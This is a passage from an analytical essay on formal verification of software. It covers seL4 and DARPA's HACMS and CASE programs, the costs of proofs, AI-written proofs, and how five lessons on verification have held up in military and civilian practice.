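Fisher and colleagues argue that whether proofs are worth their price depends on what bugs cost and who pays. Society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. If companies in some industries had to pay for the damage, "the costs of verification might become a very good investment".

Verifying a small, critical component could be worth the cost. At the seL4 team's rates, proving a new kernel correct would take about six person-years and cost less than $1 million. After two researchers took remote control of a Jeep in 2015, its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles, which would have cost more than such a proof even at a dollar per vehicle.

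The argument is weaker for a large product, because its proof would cost disproportionately more. A company that faced damages would first look for cheaper ways to avoid them, such as a tool like Infer, a memory-safe language or an insurance policy. It would also have trouble estimating the benefit of a proof. Engineers can roughly estimate what random failures cost, but as Fisher and colleagues point out, an intelligent attacker steers a system toward its weakest point. Liability might also miss some of the most important code. As *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out, everyone who uses a free library such as OpenSSL would benefit from a proof, but the cost would fall mainly on its maintainers.

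At least one company has already taken on more responsibility for its software. Gardner mentions that Altran UK delivered verified air-traffic control software with a contractual guarantee to fix any bugs found. But repairing a bug is much cheaper than compensating people for the harm it caused, so we can infer little from this example about how companies would respond to full liability.

### Proofs written by AI

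All of these costs are for proofs written by people, but language models can now write proofs too. A model's mistakes in a proof don't endanger anyone, because the proof assistant rejects every invalid step and the model can try again.

In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* reported a test of this approach on theorems from seL4. The model had 7 billion parameters, small enough for an organization to run on its own machines, and got up to 256 attempts at each theorem. It proved "a substantial portion" of them, and its success rate varied by type of theorem. The seL4 team had already decided what to prove.

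Much larger projects followed in the autumn. Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith (*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The libraries came with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). It also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

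A typical proof was about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, which is longer than everything the seL4 team had written by 2014. Most of these proofs establish only memory safety, so their length does not make them a greater achievement. Claude went further for one piece of code, proving that the zlib compression software in the Linux kernel follows the published standard.

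Google DeepMind tried to prove stronger properties of a single product. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal provides its main cryptographic protections. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), says only "over three million". Nobody has to read the proof, but people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009.

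These results weaken several of the 2017 obstacles. The effort required has fallen most, and the length of a proof no longer indicates how much human labor went into it. The loss of speed disappears when the proof covers code already in use, as with Signal. Expertise still matters, though fewer people may need it. A person guided DeepMind's specification-writing agent. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the security company Zellic also combined AI models with expert guidance to verify the behavior of an entire Linux program on x86, the usual processor type in PCs.

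Work on seL4's proofs is still slow. The company Proofcraft (2026) announced proofs of the kernel's functional correctness on 64-bit ARM processors in 2024, its integrity in 2025 and its confidentiality in August 2026.

False assumptions are the obstacle that AI has changed least. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the HACMS vehicles support their point, because an AI prover would have proved a geofence correct against a bad specification as readily as against a good one.

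## The five lessons and how they have held up

Fisher and colleagues draw five lessons from the verified programs in their table: don't verify existing code, don't verify all the code, test before you prove, automate, and write in restricted languages. They think these "may eventually become best practices".

### Writing the code and the proof together

Someone who wants to verify an existing program first has to work out what it should do, by searching the code and documentation for properties the programmers may never have written down. Pike describes a drone that stored its flight plan's waypoints in a buffer. The programmers assumed that no plan would exceed a small fixed number of waypoints, but the code did not check this, so a longer plan could overflow the buffer. Anyone verifying that code later would have to discover the assumption and decide what the drone should do with a plan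 that is too long. A programmer who knows the code must be verified has to settle such questions at the start, and can also choose designs that are easier to reason about.

The article's own table includes an exception, cryptographic code from OpenSSL, whose programmers had not planned for a proof. But the code was short, and a published standard already defined what it should compute. Anthropic's AI-written proofs are a much larger exception because they cover libraries already in use, though they mostly prove memory safety. Because the libraries had fuzz tests, Claude had to do little searching for properties to prove.

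DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (April 2025) lists the move away from verifying existing code among the reasons formal methods became practical, but it also promotes the agency's tools as a way to secure the military's "massive catalog of deployed legacy code". DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) describes tools that extract a model of a program's behavior from its source code and then check that model for problems. Such tools can find flaws without a complete specification, so they don't refute the original advice against verifying existing code, which concerned proofs of correctness. That advice still seems right for people writing such proofs by hand, but it is now too strong as a general rule.

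### Leaving most of the code unverified

HACMS avoided verifying everything through what Launchbury named a "seismic security retrofit", after the practice of strengthening old buildings against earthquakes. The helicopter's mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ as one large application on Linux. Klein and colleagues explain, in simplified form, how the engineers changed it:

1. They put the whole application, with its copy of Linux, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on seL4. This added no security, because an attacker who got into the application still controlled all of it, but it made the next step possible.
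2. They split the application between two virtual machines, one for communicating with the ground and one for navigating by camera, and gave both access to the network through a small separate component. Partitions could exchange messages only over channels that the engineers had defined, so they kept those channels narrow. More partitions would have given stronger isolation, but would also have meant more engineering work and slower communication.
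3. They rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission management software to run directly on seL4. This removed an entire copy of Linux from the code that an attacker could exploit. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine.
4. They assessed the whole system by asking what an attacker could do from each component. The network component was ordinary C code, but the traffic through it was encrypted, so an attacker who controlled it still could not forge a command. From the camera's partition, an attacker could send false data to the mission manager, which therefore had to check what it received.

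Isolation alone can secure a property that depends only on which components can reach which others. For example, it prevents the camera software from reading the encryption keys or sending its own commands to the flight computer, whatever code the camera software runs.

Ensuring that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer takes more than isolation, because the cryptographic component must also work correctly. Isolation can stop other software from tampering with a geofence, but it cannot guarantee that the geofence enforces the right boundary, that the camera's data are true, or that an authorized command is sensible. Klein and colleagues expect their approach to become less useful when a property depends on many or large trusted components, or when the architecture changes while the system is running.

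Someone also has to decide which code is critical, and Pike warns that this is partly a gamble. An engineer can weigh how critical each component is against how likely it is to contain an exploitable bug. But an attacker who breaks one critical component may gain access to others that everyone thought were out of reach, and there is no formula for how much verification each part deserves.

This advice has the best evidence behind it, because the attackers in Phase 2 had full control of an unverified partition and still could not disrupt the flight. Others have since adopted the design. Amorim and colleagues used seL4 to separate the popular autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 from their networking software, and added a monitor that rejects harmful commands even from an authorized sender. They worked in simulation and found seL4 hard to use because it lacks basic features such as a file system. Collins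 Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified mission software for a group of drones in a virtual machine on seL4, also in simulation. Running existing software in a virtual machine is roughly the first step of the retrofit, and most of the security comes from the later steps.

### Testing before proving

Any attempt to prove a buggy program functionally correct will fail, and the person writing the proof must then work out whether the fault lies in the code, the specification or the proof. A test that crashes the program reveals the same bug in seconds. Fisher and colleagues therefore want developers to remove the obvious bugs first, using tools that take less effort, and to rely on the proof to expose unusual cases that nobody thought to test.

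They give no figures for how much work this saves, but the logic is hard to dispute. Pike gives similar advice ("do the easy stuff first"), listing coding standards, fuzz testing, several commercial static analyzers, and a rule that the code must compile without warnings. None of this requires expertise in verification, and Pike says that engineers often neglect it even in life-critical systems. Pike also cites the Space Shuttle software group, which reduced errors to about two per million lines without formal verification, largely through its culture.

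The military's problem is often with testing late in a project. When the Air Force upgrades the software of an older weapon system, developmental and security testing can take 12 to 18 months, according to DARPA. The agency wants developers to find flaws with formal tools before then. This is compatible with the article's advice, since a programmer can still run quick tests before using those tools.

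### Automating the work

HACMS automated much of the reasoning about how an aircraft's components fit together. A tool called AGREE breaks a proof about the whole system into smaller proofs about its parts. Each component has a contract with assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs.

Cofer, Amundson and colleagues give an example from CASE, a later DARPA project, in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (2022). A route planner sends flight plans to a geofence monitor, which passes them to a waypoint manager. If the waypoint manager assumes that every plan stays inside the permitted area, AGREE checks whether the monitor guarantees this. It also checks whether the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee required of the whole system. If they don't, AGREE produces a counterexample, a scenario in which every component meets its contract but the system still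 fails.

Comparing contracts takes far less computation than searching every state of the complete system. But AGREE does not analyze the insides of the lowest-level components, so engineers need other evidence, such as model checking or tests, that each one satisfies its contract. Cofer and colleagues describe how the HACMS team used AGREE on the helicopter to check a protocol that lets several ground stations share control of an aircraft. For instance, the aircraft must not let a station set waypoints if that station is only permitted to operate the camera.

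Some claims are harder to express as contracts, and for these the team built Resolute. It produces an assurance case, a tree in which each claim rests on narrower claims and ultimately on evidence. In CASE, the claim that a component receives only well-formed messages rested on four others:

- The code of the filter in front of the component meets its contract.
- AGREE has confirmed that this contract serves its purpose in the system.
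- The filter is still in the right place.
- No path leads around it.

Resolute checks the design against the current model of the architecture. If an engineer later adds a connection that bypasses the filter, the claim is no longer supported.

A third tool, Trusted Build, used the same model to generate the software image for each aircraft, including the schedules and the "glue code" that carries messages between components. It supported seL4, eChronos, VxWorks and Linux. Glue code is tedious to write by hand, and mistakes in it are dangerous. Pike cites research on hacked cars which found that nearly all the vulnerabilities arose at the interfaces between code from different organizations. But most of Trusted Build was unverified, so a bug in it could have invalidated what the other tools had established.

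Automation also helps when software changes. A proof assistant can rerun an old proof against new code and show where the proof fails, so people have to repair only those parts. The seL4 developers and their partners maintain more than a million lines of proof this way, but large changes still take a long time. Proofcraft finished verifying the kernel's real-time version in June 2026 after years of work, and that verification covers only RISC-V processors.

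Vehicles often run versions of seL4 that the proofs don't fully cover. When Klein and colleagues described HACMS, the complete set of proofs applied to ARMv7 processors. For the variant that uses the processor's support for virtual machines, the team had proved functional correctness but not isolation. The quadcopter hosted Linux in a virtual machine on an ARM processor, so it probably ran this variant. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, and Klein and colleagues list no current proof for x86. If Boeing kept that processor, the helicopter flew with an unverified version of seL4. The isolation withstood the Red Team, which suggests that the differences did little harm, but they make DARPA's phrase "mathematically guaranteed" even less justified than it first appears.

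### Restricting the language

Ivory prevents memory errors by leaving out the features of C that cause them. Cofer and colleagues list the main restrictions:

- A program cannot request memory from the heap while it runs, so it cannot go on using memory that it has given back.
- It cannot do arithmetic on pointers, the variables that hold memory addresses, so it cannot calculate its way out of its own data.
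- Pointers cannot be empty, and arrays have fixed lengths.
- A cast, which converts a value from one type to another, must either lead to a type that can hold every possible value or come with a default for values that don't fit.

Conversions between types in C can cause bugs that are easy to overlook. Pike gives an example based on a real bug that Galois found while moving an autopilot from an 8-bit processor to a 32-bit one. Subtracting 250 from 10 in C gives −240, but converting that result to an unsigned byte gives 16. A check that the result is positive therefore fails before the conversion and succeeds after it.

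Pike also gives a theoretical reason to prefer weak languages. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program in a general-purpose language has a given nontrivial property of behavior, but a computer can decide some useful properties automatically if the language is sufficiently limited. Ivory's programmers recover much of the lost power by using Haskell, a full programming language, to generate the restricted code before the aircraft runs it. For example, they used linear algebra to describe how the quadcopter estimates its own motion, and Haskell expanded the description into safe C.

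Ivory does not prove that code does what it is meant to do. Fisher and colleagues hoped that restricted languages would generate proofs along with the code, and CASE achieved this for some small components. Its tool SPLAT turns the contract of a filter or monitor into a program and proves that the final machine code has the same meaning as the contract, which amounts to functional correctness. SPLAT's programs reclaim unused memory automatically as they run, so they are a poor choice where timing must be strictly predictable.

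### Who can use these methods

The article lists a shortage of experts among the obstacles, so it matters who did the work on the helicopter. Klein and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers did most of it, and that engineers without training in formal methods can carry out such a retrofit. Cofer and colleagues say in one place that Boeing's engineers had "some support from the technology researchers", but in another that those engineers did all the modification and re-engineering. The first version is more believable, since the researchers had invented the tools and were working on the same program. The engineers came from both Boeing's defense business and its research arm, so the work was not confined to research staff.

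CASE provided a more informative trial. Collins Aerospace engineers who develop cockpit systems and had no experience with formal methods did most of the work of adding wireless tablets to the avionics of a CH-47F Chinook helicopter. They analyzed the design for weaknesses, added filters and monitors, and isolated components with seL4. Cofer and colleagues report that the engineers finished on time and within budget. The researchers helped them write the contracts, and the engineers wrote the network adapters by hand because the tools could not generate them. Poor documentation slowed the work on the tablets, and the monitors needed more processing time than the engineers had expected. The system ran in a laboratory, on a processor for which nobody had yet updated seL4's proofs.

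These projects support only the claim that ordinary engineers can build with verified components and use tools that hide most of the mathematics, as long as experts are available. The engineers did not write proofs like seL4's, and those at Collins needed help with specifications, which is worrying because bad specifications caused some of the failures that remained at the end of HACMS.

The evidence on cost is weaker still. Klein and colleagues say developers can now build some high-assurance systems for less than traditional testing costs, but they give no figures. Pike calls lower cost a hypothesis and hopes someone will test it one day.

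### Would military buyers demand proofs?

Fisher and colleagues hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which military agencies would start to require proofs of correctness in their contracts and companies would develop the skills to win the work. The companies could then use the same skills on civilian products such as pacemakers and insulin pumps.

HACMS began looking for users in its last phase, through studies with several military programs. The studied systems included small ground robots, kits that make transport vehicles autonomous, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study ended with a report identifying HACMS technologies that might help, and some included a demonstration on part of the system. Fisher and colleagues do not report that any of these programs had committed to using the technology.

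Congress also directed the Department of Defense to study the methods and tools developed under HACMS and similar programs, in a clause of the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act that Fisher quotes in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. The clause did not require contractors to use these methods, so they could ignore it without losing business.

By 2025, DARPA was still trying to create demand for formal methods. It acknowledged that their complexity had until recently kept them from wide use in the defense industry. It said it had since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but did not say whether any were in regular service. The quadcopter's autopilot was free for anyone to use but had few users.

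In June 2025, the Air Force agreed to try the tools on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, the first of four planned demonstrations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. Fisher, who by then directed the responsible DARPA office, was promoting them. The engineers were to analyze past versions of the Reaper's software to show that formal methods find flaws better than conventional testing does. The results would be useful evidence, but analyzing old software is much easier than rebuilding an aircraft. The Air Force also chose the Reaper partly because its technical and cultural barriers were low, so success there would not show that the tools suit more difficult programs.

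DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* says that projects of this kind will each last about two years and assess the cost, time and expertise that formal methods require. They may therefore finally test Pike's hypothesis, and results from the Reaper are due around mid-2027. DARPA also plans to fund smaller projects in which attackers test a system before and after its retrofit. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025) says the aim is to "kick-start" widespread adoption.

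The U.S. Army has tried formal methods on the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. The Army's *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* reports that even attackers who had hacked the vehicle could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. If so, the central result of HACMS also holds for another vehicle.

The money in these projects flows in the opposite direction from what Fisher and colleagues hoped. DARPA offers contractors funding to try formal methods and plans a guide to best practices, but its descriptions of the two programs mention no requirement that a supplier deliver proofs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also supported Proofcraft's work on seL4's security proofs for 64-bit ARM processors. Such subsidies can make formal methods cheaper for the next user, but a company that prefers conventional testing can still compete for most military work.
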